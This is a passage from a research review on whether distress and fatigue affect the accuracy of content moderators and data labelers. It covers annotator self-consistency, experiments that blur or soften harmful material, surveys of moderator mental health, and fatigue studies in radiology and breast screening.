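Researchers need to know how often people change their labels anyway before they blame a changed label on strain. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) asked crowd workers to label 50 texts as offensive or not, then to label them again two weeks later. The workers also did three other language tasks. Of the 30 who began, 16 finished everything.

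Annotators who labeled the same texts twice gave the same answer about offensiveness 74.4% of the time on average. Agreement on the other tasks ranged from 69.2% for judging whether a text was positive or negative to 80.5% for a grammatical question about what a word refers to. An earlier study of hate speech by some of the same researchers had found a similar rate. With only two possible answers, someone who guessed at random both times would agree with themselves about half the time.

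The researchers had chosen texts that earlier annotators disagreed about, so labels in an ordinary queue should be much more stable. For borderline content, though, the result suggests that drift is hard to measure. If a labeler reviews 50 texts like these twice and changes 13 of the labels, with each change equally likely to go in either direction, the number of flags will typically rise or fall by three or four, or about 7 percentage points. In one person's results, the 4.6-point drop in offensive labels would be indistinguishable from this chance variation. Reducing the variation to around 1.6 points would take about 1,000 such texts or a large group of labelers, which Kern and colleagues had.

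Percentage agreement also doesn't show the direction of the changes. If seven of 13 changed labels go from offensive to acceptable, the labeler's overall leniency has barely changed, but if 12 do, the labeler has probably become more lenient. Researchers who collect repeat labels could easily report the number of changes in each direction alongside percentage agreement, which would distinguish ordinary inconsistency from a shift in the labeler's standard.

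Unstable labels do not seem to come only from ambiguous texts, so setting those texts aside might not solve the problem. Abercrombie and colleagues had two experts classify the texts as ambiguous, subjective or straightforward, but the experts often disagreed, and their final categories did not explain which labels changed. The researchers mention inattention as another possible cause. Repeat labels, which would help investigate this further, are rarely available. A search of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers found only 56 that reported how consistent annotators were with themselves.

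Two earlier studies that Abercrombie and colleagues describe found that people became less consistent as the gap between labeling an item and labeling it again grew, in one case from minutes to days and in the other from a week to a month. A moderator who sees the same post twice in a day may remember the first answer, so repeating items within a day would make labels look more stable than they are. New gold items avoid this problem, and statistical monitoring can help separate a real change from chance.

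Other research places more emphasis on lasting differences between annotators. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) divides the variation in a set of labels into parts that belong to the item, the annotator and the relations between annotators. In its case study, disagreement came largely from consistent personal tendencies and from pairs of annotators who regularly agreed or clashed. Ambiguous items contributed less than one would expect if there were a single right answer. The role of personal tendencies fits the finding that racist beliefs predict how people rate racist posts. But if each person works only once, researchers can't tell a bad day from a lasting tendency, so someone who flagged very little after sleeping badly would look tolerant.

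Measuring mood would help with this, but very little of this research has done so. None of the experiments by Kern, Hata, Rzeszotarski, Pandey, Abercrombie and their colleagues recorded mood or distress alongside label accuracy. Qiu's doctoral thesis on crowd workers does analyze the role of mood, but it did not involve harmful content. Adding a mood measure would be easy. Kern and colleagues already ended their task with questions about the workers and how they had found the work, so a short mood scale before and after would have added perhaps a minute. Researchers who alter harmful material to protect moderators have more reason to ask people how they feel.

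## Experiments that blur or soften harmful images

Some researchers blur or reword harmful material to protect labelers, then measure how the labelers feel and how accurate their labels are. These experiments give direct evidence about labeling altered material but weaker evidence about whether distress causes errors, because blurring a wound makes it both less upsetting and harder to recognize.

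### Uncovering a blurred image

Dang, Riedl and Lease (2018), in *But Who Protects the Moderators?*, asked how little of an image a worker needs to see to tell that it is objectionable. They collected 785 images of pornography, violence and harmless scenes, and built tools for uncovering parts of a blurred image. Their pilot used only harmless images. Das, Dang and Lease (2020) reported the full experiment, run on Amazon Mechanical Turk, in *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*.

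Each worker sorted three sexual, three violent and three harmless images. Some workers saw the originals, and others saw a medium or strong blur that they could not change. Three more groups started with the strong blur and could uncover the image. One group used a slider, another clicked to clear small areas permanently, and the third hovered the mouse over an area to clear it briefly.

Fixed blur lowered workers' accuracy by 11.5 percentage points at the medium level and 26.9 points at the strong level, compared with workers who saw the originals. Workers who could uncover the image were about as accurate as those who saw the originals. They scored 4.5 points lower with the slider, 1.6 points lower with clicking and 0.4 points higher with hovering, and none of these differences was statistically significant. Completion times did not differ significantly either. Das and colleagues expected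 the task and its questionnaires to take about 14 minutes.

The emotional benefits depended on the question. In the hover group, 18% agreed that the work would leave them emotionally drained, compared with 40% of those who saw the originals and 51% of those who had to click. Workers with the slider reported more positive feelings than those who saw the originals, but the tools made no clear difference to negative feelings. The exhaustion questions asked workers to predict how they would feel doing this as a job, when they had just seen nine images.

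The hover tool could also help explain errors. It works much like the mouse-controlled window in Edgar and colleagues' study of disgust. If a platform recorded which areas labelers uncovered, it could check whether a labeler who missed a wound had looked at it.

### Professional reviewers and grayscale

Karunakaran and Ramakrishan (2019), in *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*, tested simpler changes on Google's reviewers during their normal work. The reviewers spent two weeks with unaltered images, then two weeks with altered ones. In the second period, 76 people saw the images in grayscale and 37 saw them blurred. They could switch a gray image back to color or hover over a blurred one to see the original.

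Reviewers reported more positive feelings with grayscale and fewer with blur, which irritated them. Neither change significantly affected their negative feelings. The before-and-after design makes these results hard to interpret, since a milder queue in the second fortnight could also have improved reviewers' moods. They also knew that the images had changed and may have expected to feel better.

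Karunakaran and Ramakrishan also measured review quality and handling time, but later researchers disagree about the results. Das and colleagues cite the study as evidence that blur reduces accuracy, while *HateBuffer* describes performance as unharmed. Das and colleagues also report that reviewers using grayscale still flagged the most violent and extreme images effectively. Those are probably the easiest violations to recognize, so this finding is weak evidence that reviewers would also catch borderline ones.

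### Cartoon car crashes

In *Exploring Intervention Techniques to Alleviate Negative Emotions during Video Content Moderation Tasks* (2024), Lee, Seo and colleagues showed ten short clips of car crashes to 280 American crowd workers, 40 in each of seven conditions. After each clip, workers answered three questions about the weather, the location and the number of cars involved. They rated ten negative emotions before and after the task.

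| Condition | Negative emotions that rose significantly | Average correct answers out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Original clips | 6 | 22.4 |
| Blur | 5 | 18.0 |
| Grayscale | 6 | 21.1 |
| Cartoon version | 0 | 13.2 |
| Original clips with pleasant videos in between | 1 | 21.1 |
| Original clips with motivational text | 9 | 22.5 |
| Original clips with motivational videos | 6 | 22.9 |

Turning the clips into cartoons seems to have protected people's moods, but it removed so much detail that they got more than half the answers wrong. Blurring the clips reduced accuracy less but did little to protect their moods.

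The evidence on mood is weaker than it looks in the table. Lee and colleagues tested each group's change separately instead of comparing the changes directly, and a significant rise in one group but not another does not show that the two groups differ. The task was also milder and simpler than moderation, since the clips showed no injured people and workers had no policy to apply.

### Masked targets and softened insults

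Text allows more selective changes. In *HateBuffer*, 80 people, 11 of whom had experience as moderators, decided whether to delete each of 100 Korean news comments, half of which were hate speech. One group saw the comments with the target covered, so a comment blaming women for the country's problems no longer showed who was being blamed. A second saw them with the insults softened by an AI model. A third saw both changes but could click to reveal the original words, and a control group saw the unaltered comments.

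| Group | Hateful comments deleted | Acceptable comments deleted | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original comments | 62% | 4% | 10.8 |
| Target covered | 54% | 4% | 10.9 |
| Insults softened | 67% | 7% | 15.7 |
| Both, with originals on request | 71% | 13% | 15.1 |

The paper reports accuracy and the share of hateful comments deleted. Because half the comments were hateful, readers can calculate the share of acceptable comments deleted from those two figures, to within about a percentage point.

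Accuracy was 79% both for people who saw the originals and for those who could reveal them, but those who could reveal them seem to have had fewer misses and more false alarms. Their average rates correspond to a criterion of about 0.3 and a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.7, compared with 0.7 and 2.1 for people who saw the originals. With only 20 people per group, these differences could be due to chance, and the differences in accuracy and in hateful comments deleted were not statistically significant.

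People in all three altered conditions rated the hateful comments as less severe than the control group did, yet two of those groups deleted more of them. Munzert and colleagues found a similar mismatch between severity ratings and deletions. Extra time may have contributed to the higher deletions, since the same two groups spent about five seconds longer on each comment. A control group that had to wait five seconds before answering would help test this.

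An AI-written description could spare the labeler from seeing an image, but the labeler could then apply the policy only to the details in the description. If a description of the Al-Shifa hospital video had included injured people but left out their wounds, a labeler relying on it could not have judged whether internal organs were visible. An experiment on such descriptions would need to score the descriptions and the labels separately, because a miss could come from either the model or the labeler.

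### Two effects that can cancel out

Suppose distress lowers a labeler's sensitivity by 0.2, and blur lowers it by another 0.2 by hiding detail. Suppose also that blur removes all the distress. With invented numbers, the possibilities are:

| | Original image | Blurred image |
|---|---|---|
| Distressed labeler | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Calm labeler | 2.0 | 1.8 |

A blurring experiment compares distressed people who see the original image with calm people who see a blurred version. If both groups have a sensitivity of 1.8, the researcher can't tell whether distress and blur lowered sensitivity by the same amount or neither had any effect.

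This kind of cancellation can occur only if blurring reduces distress, and blurring often doesn't seem to. In *HateBuffer*, mood and fatigue worsened by similar amounts in all four groups, so the groups' similar accuracy is almost no evidence about whether distress causes errors.

Two experiments with the same problem used the image moderation exercise described earlier, which asked a follow-up question after each "yes". In one, researchers randomly assigned 309 American crowd workers to see 32 images in their original form, blurred or in grayscale. The groups did not differ significantly in mood, anxiety or the number of unwanted memories of the images shortly afterwards. People who saw blurred images said they had put a lot of effort into imagining the missing details, which might explain why blurring didn't help.

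The pleasant videos in the car crash experiment offer a better test, because they may have improved people's moods without hiding anything in the clips. If distress had been causing many errors, workers who saw these videos should have done better than those who saw only the crashes. Instead, they averaged 21.1 correct answers, while the crash-only group averaged 22.4. Similarly, more negative emotions rose in the group shown motivational text, but its accuracy was almost unchanged. These results count against mild distress having a large effect on how accurately people answer simple questions about a video. They are not decisive, because the pleasant videos may also have distracted people, which could have offset any benefit to accuracy.

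### Judging the same unaltered images

To separate the effect of distress from the effect of seeing less detail, researchers should vary distress first, then have everyone label the same unaltered items, whose correct labels are known. For example, they could randomly assign moderators to watch an hour of violent footage, the same footage heavily blurred, or equally demanding footage of traffic. The moderators would then report their mood and label the same set of hate speech comments and images, including borderline ones. The researchers would use these labels to calculate sensitivity and criterion.

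If distress causes errors, people who watched the unaltered violence should do worst on the test, and those who watched the blurred version should do better, provided the blur left them calmer. If the groups' moods were the same, equal accuracy would not be evidence that distress has no effect on accuracy. To measure separately how the loss of visual detail affects accuracy, the researchers could give other labelers blurred and unblurred versions of harmless pictures with equally fine details, such as pictures of damaged products.

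The test should include material unlike the footage, to limit comparison effects. Asking people to watch the footage without labeling it would also avoid teaching one group to expect more violations than another. The test items should appear in different random orders, some immediately after the footage and others half an hour later, to show how long any effect lasts.

### How large a loss the studies could have missed

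A nonsignificant difference in accuracy is reassuring only if the study could have detected a loss that matters. None of these experiments can confidently rule out a five-percentage-point drop in the share of violations caught, which would mean 50 more misses for every 1,000 harmful items.

In *HateBuffer*, the group with covered targets deleted 8 percentage points fewer hateful comments than the control group. The published averages and standard deviations give a 95% interval from 27 points fewer to 11 points more. For the group that could reveal the originals, the interval runs from 8 points fewer to 26 points more. In the car crash experiment, the 95% interval for grayscale's effect on accuracy runs from a loss of 13 points to a gain of 4, and the interval for pleasant videos is almost the same.

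Das and colleagues planned 100 assignments per condition, but their published percentages fit groups of only about 30 to 38. Each worker judged nine images, so a single error changed a worker's score by 11 percentage points. If scores typically varied by 15 points between workers, the results would not rule out a drop in accuracy of about 7 points with the hover tool. They had also removed ambiguous images, where a hidden detail is most likely to matter.

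In the randomized image experiment, people recognized an average of between 13.4 and 13.6 of 14 clear violations in every format. But the researchers had chosen images that people could recognize even when blurred, and they excluded 15 people who missed more than three of the violations. They also excluded 40 people who misjudged any of eight harmless images, so the remaining sample had no false alarms on those images. These exclusions made sense for a study of mood among attentive participants, but they make the accuracy figures nearly useless for detecting whether blur reduces accuracy.

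A larger trial would be feasible for crowd work. If people's accuracy varies as much as it did in *HateBuffer*, researchers would need about 490 people per group for an 80% chance of ruling out a five-point loss in accuracy when the alteration causes none. Testing each person both with and without the alteration would probably require far fewer people.

### From minutes to months

Short trials are more informative about the loss of visual detail than about the emotional benefits of blurring. A blur that hides a severed finger does so from the first day. Moderators may learn which areas to uncover, however, so a short trial could overstate how much detail they miss in the long run. The emotional benefits are harder to predict, because a small relief could add up over months or disappear once the tool is no longer new. An experiment with nine images or twenty minutes of comments cannot show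 whether blurring prevents secondary traumatic stress, or whether it slows desensitization enough to change later labels.

Longer studies have been too small or too loosely controlled to fill this gap. Karunakaran and Ramakrishan followed reviewers for four weeks in total. Lee and colleagues had nine people use cartoon versions and pleasant videos for three days, and three weeks later the participants reported no significant changes in their daily lives or emotions. Results from so few people watching such mild clips are weak evidence about moderators who watch real violence every day.

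Platforms that already offer blur could run a better trial by randomly assigning each moderator's default setting for three months, while letting everyone uncover images as needed. Comparing people who choose blur with people who don't would be misleading. In the second of the two image experiments, 70% of participants chose the original images, and about half of those said they wanted their decisions to be accurate. Those who chose blur or grayscale later rated their unwanted memories as more distressing, perhaps because they were more sensitive from the start. After the three months, all the moderators should label the same unaltered gold items, so that any lasting effect on their judgment can be separated from the effect of the blur itself.

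## Surveys, clinical studies and testimony from moderators

Experiments that last a few minutes cannot show what months of moderation do to people, so some researchers have surveyed moderators. These surveys leave little doubt that distress is common, although the rate varies a lot between workplaces and with how distress is measured. They are much weaker evidence about labeling errors, because none of the surveys described here compared people's answers with the accuracy of their labels.

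### How many moderators are distressed

*The Psychological Well-Being of Content Moderators* (2021), a research review by Steiger, Bharucha and colleagues, found no scientific study of how many moderators had PTSD. Two of the researchers worked for the contractor TaskUs. Surveys have appeared since, but *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025) mentions only a few recent attempts to measure or improve moderators' well-being, with little agreement on what to measure.

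Three of the surveys used the CORE-10, which asks ten questions about anxiety, depression, trauma and daily functioning over the past week. Each answer scores from 0 to 4, so totals run from 0 to 40. A score of 11 or more is typical of people in clinical samples, and 25 or more indicates severe distress.

Ruth Spence and colleagues ran the earliest of the three studies, *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*. They recruited moderators through professional networks and social media, and encouraged them to pass the survey on. In *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, Spence and DeMarco repeated the survey at one company in the entertainment industry, where about 80% of the moderators responded. Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Content Exposure*, advertised for participants in online groups of African moderators and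 included former moderators.

| Survey | Respondents | High scores on the CORE-10 |
|---|---|---|
| *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing* | 188, mostly women, with the largest group in Europe | 34.6% in the "moderate-to-severe" range |
| *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* | 160 at one company, mostly men and mostly in Asia | 24.4% in the "moderate-to-severe" range |
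| Abdelkadir and colleagues | 134 in Africa, 62% of them former moderators | 55% at about 20 points or more |

The gap between the last two rows is wider than the percentages suggest. Spence and DeMarco sorted everyone into healthy, low-to-mild and moderate-to-severe groups, so their 24.4% must include people with moderate distress. Abdelkadir and colleagues grouped moderate distress separately and excluded it from their 55%. The average scores, 10.7 at the company and 21.9 in Africa, are easier to compare.

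Exposure probably explains part of the difference. At the company, only 29% of moderators saw something distressing every day, and they scored four to five points higher than colleagues who saw such material less often. Two-thirds of the African moderators saw it several times a day. Recruitment may explain another part, since moderators who join online groups for moderators may have more to complain about than others.

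Moderators' distress is hard to compare with the general population's because published averages for the population differ. Abdelkadir and colleagues give an average CORE-10 score of 9.9, while Spence and DeMarco cite a study of 535 adults that found 4.7. The company's moderators scored barely above the first figure but more than twice the second, and the African moderators scored far above both. The lower figure seems more plausible, because an average of 9.9 would put a large part of the public above a threshold meant to identify people who need treatment.

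Researchers have paid less attention to data annotators. Steiger and colleagues mention that some annotators on a project at the Linguistic Data Consortium, which produces language datasets, had nightmares after intensive work on ordinary news articles. They also quote an anonymous researcher who struggled to get enough labels because the annotation was so emotionally taxing. Such a shortage could distort a dataset if annotators avoid the worst items, even if every label they give is correct.

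### Questionnaires and clinical interviews

Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *I've Seen Enough*, surveyed 166 moderators who worked for international contractors, mainly in Asia and Latin America. On separate self-report questionnaires, 25.9% scored high enough for probable PTSD and 48.5% for probable depression. A high score is not a diagnosis, and for PTSD the two can differ a great deal.

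They also compared 19 moderators near Seattle with 26 data labelers and technical support workers, who had similar pay and hours but did not expect to see upsetting material. Based on a questionnaire, 26% of the moderators and 15% of the comparison group had probable PTSD, a difference that was not statistically significant. Trained interviewers then assessed everyone and diagnosed current PTSD in one moderator and nobody in the comparison group. With only 19 moderators in the study, the true rate among similar moderators could be anywhere from under 1% to about 26%.

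The interviewers rated the moderators' PTSD symptoms as more severe on average, partly because they rated symptoms only in people who had been through a qualifying trauma. Under the psychiatric manual DSM-5, repeatedly viewing horrific material can qualify if it is part of someone's job. All 19 moderators therefore had a qualifying trauma, compared with one person in the other group. The other 25 people in that group seem to have been counted as having zero severity.

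The evidence on depression is somewhat better. Three of the 19 moderators had a current mood disorder, compared with none of the 26 other workers, and 11 moderators had had major depression in the past, compared with 7 of the other workers. Some of that depression may have started before the job. The other workers reported more problems with alcohol.

Intrusive memories may matter more for labeling than diagnoses do. The international moderators reported an average of 13 work-related intrusive memories in two weeks, or roughly one a day. Suppose a moderator makes 500 decisions a day, and each memory disturbs the next five. Only about 1% of the labels would be at risk, and many of those would still be correct. Moderators differ widely, though, and one with 100 such memories in two weeks would have about 7% of their labels at risk.

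### Who leaves before the survey

Nearly all of these studies are cross-sectional, meaning they measure each person once. They can show that moderators who see more distressing content are more distressed, but not that the content caused the distress. Distressed people may remember more of the content as upsetting, and the queues with the most distressing content may also have the strictest managers. Gauthier and colleagues followed their American group for three months, but even they had no measurements from before people started the job.

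Surveys of current moderators can understate distress because they miss people who have quit. Suppose 100 moderators start together, 40 become badly distressed, and 25 of those 40 quit while no one else does. A survey of the remaining 75 would find 15 distressed people, or 20%, although the job had badly distressed 40% of the original group. The 80% response rate at Spence and DeMarco's company reduces the bias from people who don't answer surveys, but not the bias from people who have already left.

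Moderators themselves describe this kind of turnover. *The Psychological Impacts of Content Moderation on Content Moderators* (Spence, Bifulco and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 11 people from eight countries who reviewed child sexual abuse material. One said that turnover was higher in the more traumatic queues than in those for bullying, election misinformation or adult nudity. Newcomers tended either to adjust in the first few months or to leave. This might be why the online survey found no relationship between time in the job and distress.

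Abdelkadir and colleagues provide rare data on former moderators. Of those who had worked on TikTok content, 16 of 34 scored in the top two bands of the CORE-10, compared with 14 of 44 current TikTok moderators. Among former Meta moderators, 38 of 49 did. Distressed people may have been more likely to leave, or their symptoms may have worsened afterwards. Losing a job is also distressing. Across the whole sample, people who had found other work scored about four points lower, controlling for the other variables in the regression. Following the same people as they leave the job would help separate these explanations, but Sarah Roberts, who has studied moderators for years, said in The Independent's *‘It’s a dirty little secret’* that she knew of no study that had done so.

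Bias can also raise the measured rates, because traumatized people may be more eager to answer a survey about trauma. This may have happened in the surveys that relied on social media. It is less of a problem in the survey that most of a company's staff answered, which did find the lowest rate of the three.

A study of current moderators could also miss labeling errors made by those who have left, as could happen with Hata and colleagues' crowd workers, especially if a contractor dismisses moderators whose accuracy falls below its target. A researcher who found no link between distress and accuracy among current staff would have to check how accurate former moderators were in their final weeks on the job.

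### Counseling, colleagues and limits on exposure

Companies usually respond to concerns about moderators' health by offering counseling. At Spence and DeMarco's company, people who used the wellbeing service had slightly fewer symptoms of secondary trauma, averaging about 46 on a scale from 17 to 85, compared with 50 for people who didn't. Their general distress was not significantly lower. Because people chose whether to use the service, this comparison could understate its benefit if the most distressed sought help, or overstate it if the healthiest found it easiest to attend.

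Privacy seems to matter. Moderators who worried about confidentiality were considerably more distressed, with average scores of about 17, compared with 12 for those who did not. In Africa, moderators told Abdelkadir and colleagues that what they said in counseling reached their managers. One calculated that two therapists could see at most 42 people a day, while more than 200 people worked each shift. All 15 moderators interviewed found the company programs unhelpful, whereas 61% at the company Spence and DeMarco studied said the service made them feel heard or valued.

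Support from colleagues is more consistently linked to lower distress. In the online survey, moderators with supportive colleagues, and those who heard how their work helped users, had lower distress and fewer symptoms of secondary trauma. After Spence et al. adjusted for these factors and guilt about breaks, the link between exposure and distress was no longer statistically significant. This doesn't prove that supportive colleagues cancel the effect of violent content, because distressed people may see their colleagues as less supportive, and adding more factors to a regression can make a real effect harder to detect.

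Researchers know little about how much exposure is safe. A clinical psychologist at Facebook, quoted by Steiger and colleagues, acknowledged that researchers had not established a threshold. Gauthier and colleagues found that hours of distressing content per day did not reliably predict PTSD or depression, but the moderators they studied typically spent around four hours a day or less on such content. With so little variation in hours, the study could easily have missed a harmful effect of longer exposure.

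Evidence on rotation comes mostly from the police. In a study described by Steiger and colleagues, 14 investigators of online child exploitation said that it helped to increase exposure gradually and to alternate the material with other tasks. The study did not measure accuracy. Rotation could improve accuracy by giving moderators relief from the worst material, or worsen it if they have to switch between policies they only half remember. A platform could test this by varying how often moderators change queues and comparing their accuracy on the same gold items.

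Whether wellbeing support improves labeling is still largely a guess. A third of the moderators at Spence and DeMarco's company said that the wellbeing service made them more productive, but that may only mean they got through more items. Steiger and colleagues cite a review of workplace counseling in other occupations, which found that it improved work performance as well as symptoms. That makes better labeling plausible, but performance in an ordinary office job is weak evidence of whether someone will spot a threat in a comment.

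### The Facebook, Sama and Kenyan cases

Much of the public's understanding of moderation comes from journalists. In 2019, they described moderators for Facebook, YouTube and Twitter whose employers audited their decisions and expected them to be right more than 95% of the time. As Steiger and colleagues recount, some moderators said the constant accuracy checks were as stressful as a quota. Facebook replied that balancing well-being, quality and productivity was "very challenging at the scale we operate in", and it gave moderators controls to blur images and mute sound. Accenture, one of the contractors, said it offered unlimited wellness time, but moderators then produced management documents that limited it to 45 minutes a week.

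These reports are good evidence of the rules people worked under, which documents can confirm, but poor evidence of how many people became ill. The journalist Casey Newton interviewed more than 100 moderators and concluded that a significant number got PTSD, but Steiger and colleagues caution that moderators who talk to reporters may have more symptoms than those who don't.

Companies have paid tens of millions of dollars to settle lawsuits by moderators with PTSD, according to *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers*. Facebook, now Meta, settled a case that accused it of failing to protect moderators from psychological injury. A settlement ends a lawsuit without a court deciding what caused the illness, but a Spanish court ruled that one moderator's mental health condition was due to work, as Spence and DeMarco mention. Whether any of these moderators had mislabeled content was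 a separate question.

Facebook hired Sama, a contractor with a hub in Kenya, in 2019 to moderate content from sub-Saharan Africa, according to Abdelkadir and colleagues. TIME reported in 2023 that Kenyan workers at Sama had later labeled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence for OpenAI, to help screen ChatGPT's content. The material was text, which some moderators told Spence, Bifulco and colleagues they found more disturbing than images. The Sama case shows that people have labeled disturbing material for AI safety systems under the same kind of outsourcing as moderators, but it does not show how accurate their labels were.

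In December 2024, The Guardian reported that more than 140 Facebook moderators in Kenya had diagnoses of severe PTSD. Only one of Gauthier and colleagues' 19 American moderators had a diagnosis, but the two groups had little in common. Most of the Americans earned at least $90,000 a year, and they averaged less than five hours a day on distressing content. The Kenyan moderators were in a legal dispute with their former employers, so they may represent the worst-affected workers. Estimating a rate from the Kenyan diagnoses would also require knowing how many people the doctors examined and how those people were chosen.

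Abdelkadir and colleagues report that African moderators are still taking platforms and contractors to court, and that more than 150 have formed a union. The researchers did not recruit anyone who currently moderates for Meta, because a news investigation had just revealed the company's secret new site and they feared that managers would watch its workers closely. One former Meta moderator told them that he couldn't get another moderation job after suing his employer. Moderators in that position have good reason to keep quiet about their mistakes as well as their health.

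### What moderators say about their mistakes

Moderators talk much more about their health than about their errors, but some of their accounts suggest how errors happen. In the clearest one, a former TikTok moderator told Abdelkadir and colleagues that when a tool covers part of an image in gray, "you're going to miss a violation", and that accuracy suffers. This supports the experiments in which blur hid detail, but the errors come from a protective measure rather than from distress itself.

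Moderators also describe exhaustion. Spence, Bifulco and colleagues interviewed one person who had been off sick for 60% of their time since starting the job and who said, "I couldn't even stay awake when I was here." That person probably labeled less well than usual. But exhaustion this severe may lead to absence more often than to bad labels, and absence leaves more work for everyone else.

Accounts of numbness are harder to interpret. Many moderators in the same study learned to shut down their feelings within a few months, which they described as a way to keep working. One compared colleagues to robots, and some stayed analytical on purpose. A former Meta moderator in Africa said that a road crash could seem funny and unreal. That reaction would matter mainly under a rule that depends on how shocking the footage is.

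One moderator who had grown numb to most material still could not bear sexual abuse of animals, partly because they had a dog. Such personal triggers are more useful to an employer looking for errors than general distress scores. If distress causes mistakes, this moderator should make more than their colleagues in that category and about as many in others.

Distress can also make people keep watching. Another moderator felt responsible for abused children and kept watching so that, in some sense, a child would not be alone. The interviewers took this as a failure to stay detached, and the extra viewing exposed the moderator to more harm than the job required. It might also have made the labels more accurate, since someone who watches to the end will notice more. A platform that encouraged quicker decisions to protect moderators' health could lose some of that accuracy.

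Spence, Bifulco and colleagues also quote a moderator from an earlier study who had worked on hate speech and began scanning white men's tattoos in the street for hate symbols. This account fits the prediction that alertness to threat leads to false alarms, but it describes life outside work. In a hate speech queue, the same habit could help the moderator recognize an obscure symbol.

Many complaints from moderators are about working conditions rather than upsetting content. Abdelkadir and colleagues cite accounts of moderators who cannot skip items and sometimes work at twice the normal speed. A moderator who hurries through a violent video to meet a quota may make the same mistake as one who hurries because it is unbearable, and no one can tell the reason from the label. By contrast, one current TikTok moderator said that after finishing an hour's videos early, he had to keep refreshing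 an empty queue so that the system would record him as busy. This adds no labels and leaves him less rested for the next batch.

Training and rules can also cause labeling errors. One moderator recalled practicing on simple, nonviolent videos, then seeing far worse material on the job. Someone trained this way might mislabel a stabbing, even while calm, because they had never applied the policy to one. Policies also change often, so a moderator may follow last month's rule. Many of the African moderators worked with expired permits and on low pay. One said that his heart failed him whenever he saw a police officer. His distress could affect his labels, but giving him milder videos wouldn't relieve it.

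Fear of audits could lead moderators to read the policy more carefully, which is the purpose of an audit. But it could also lead them to record their guess at what the auditor would say instead of their own judgment. Their scores would rise, but the company would lose the independent opinion it wanted from a second reviewer.

### Matching strain with audit scores

Bradbury, Spence and DeMarco interviewed nine moderators about their work during the COVID-19 pandemic. They describe the existing evidence on exposure, well-being and competence at work as mostly anecdotal. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that slower reactions and lower efficiency could serve as warning signs of stress in moderators. The idea is reasonable, but it depends on a link between strain and performance that nobody has yet shown in moderators.

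Employers could test the link with data they already collect. Contractors audit labels and know which queue each person worked in, how fast and for how long. Outside researchers could survey new moderators before their first upsetting item and monthly after that, then match the answers to audit results. They would also need to contact people who quit. They would have to keep individual answers from managers because, given what the African moderators say about counselors, few would answer honestly if they thought their employer could see the results.

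Such a study would need many audited labels. If an auditor checks 50 items a month and a moderator is right 95% of the time, chance alone will typically move the monthly score by about three percentage points, enough to hide a modest effect in any one person. Pooling results from 160 moderators, the number in the study at Spence and DeMarco's company, would give about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.22 between distress and accuracy. At that correlation, distress would account for roughly 5% of the variation in accuracy.

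A simple correlation between moderators' distress and their error rates would not separate the effects of distress from those of pay, training and management. Comparing each moderator's errors in months of low and high distress, in the same queue and at the same quota, would remove many of those differences. Researchers would also have to count misses and false alarms separately, since a moderator can miss more harmful content and still get a high audit score.

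## Fatigue and error in radiology, police forensics, courts and medicine

Some employers outside content moderation record each decision, its time and whether it turned out to be right. The best records come from breast screening. Over a long session, screening experts became less willing to call women back for tests, but they did not clearly miss more cancers. This evidence applies only indirectly to labeling, as does the evidence from courts and medical consultations. Police staff who classify child sexual abuse images do almost the same work as some moderators, but the two studies of how well they agree with each other did not measure distress or fatigue.

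### Reading X-rays at the end of the day

Radiologists, like moderators, look at one image after another and decide whether each shows what they are looking for. But a fracture is a physical fact, so radiologists don't have to interpret a policy to decide whether a bone is broken, and an X-ray of a broken wrist is unlikely to upset them.

In 2010, Elizabeth Krupinski and colleagues tested 20 radiologists and 20 residents (doctors in training). Each read 60 bone cases before a day of clinical work and again after one. *Fatigue in radiology* reports that accuracy fell from 0.885 to 0.852. Accuracy here is the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a reader rates a random case with a fracture as more suspicious than a random case without one. In the equal-variance model, this means sensitivity (d′) fell from about 1.70 to 1.48. With a neutral criterion, readers would miss about three more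 fractures in every 100 and raise about three more false alarms in every 100 normal cases.

The readers also reported more fatigue and eye strain after work, but the researchers did not test whether the most tired readers lost the most accuracy. *Human Factors and Human-Computer Considerations in Teleradiology and Telepathology* reports that readers took longer to first look at a fracture late in the day, and that a second experiment with CT scans confirmed the drop in accuracy. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* reports that fracture detection declined more among residents than among experienced radiologists, so new moderators might also suffer more from a long day than experienced ones.

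Evidence from hospitals that fatigue causes errors is mixed. *Errors in Radiology* describes a study in which residents on 12-hour overnight shifts made 29% of their errors in the last two hours, a sixth of the shift. This suggests fatigue, although lost sleep may matter more than long hours of work, and the residents may have read more scans in those two hours. *Discrepancies between Radiology Specialists and Residents in Fracture Detection* found no statistically significant increase in errors on evening or night shifts.

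### A million mammograms

In English breast screening, two experts examine every woman's mammograms. If both read a batch in the same order, they will both be tired when they reach the same women. Sian Taylor-Phillips and colleagues tested a remedy in a trial at 46 screening centers, published in 2016. For about half of the more than one million women, the second expert read the batch in reverse order, so that a fresh reader might catch what a tired one had missed. The change had no effect on cancer detection.

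The batches may have been too short for fatigue to matter. The median batch contained mammograms from 35 women, which take about 40 minutes to read at the average pace of 69 seconds per woman. But experts often read several batches in a row, so *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) used the trial's time stamps to follow 360 experts as they read mammograms from up to 200 women without a break of 20 minutes or more.

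The experts recalled 4.66% of women for further tests at the start of a session and 3.24% by the 200th woman, while their time per woman fell from 74 seconds to 55. The share of women in whom they found cancer did not change significantly, so most of the recalls they stopped making would have been false alarms. The women's characteristics can't explain this pattern, because it also appeared when experts read the batches in reverse. Differences between experts who prefer long sessions and those who prefer short ones can't explain it either, because it appeared at every session length.

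Although the study was large, its finding on missed cancers is uncertain. For every five additional women, the odds of detecting a cancer were multiplied by 0.998 (95% interval 0.994 to 1.0008). If that trend continued for 200 women, the interval would range from about 21% lower odds to about 3% higher odds.

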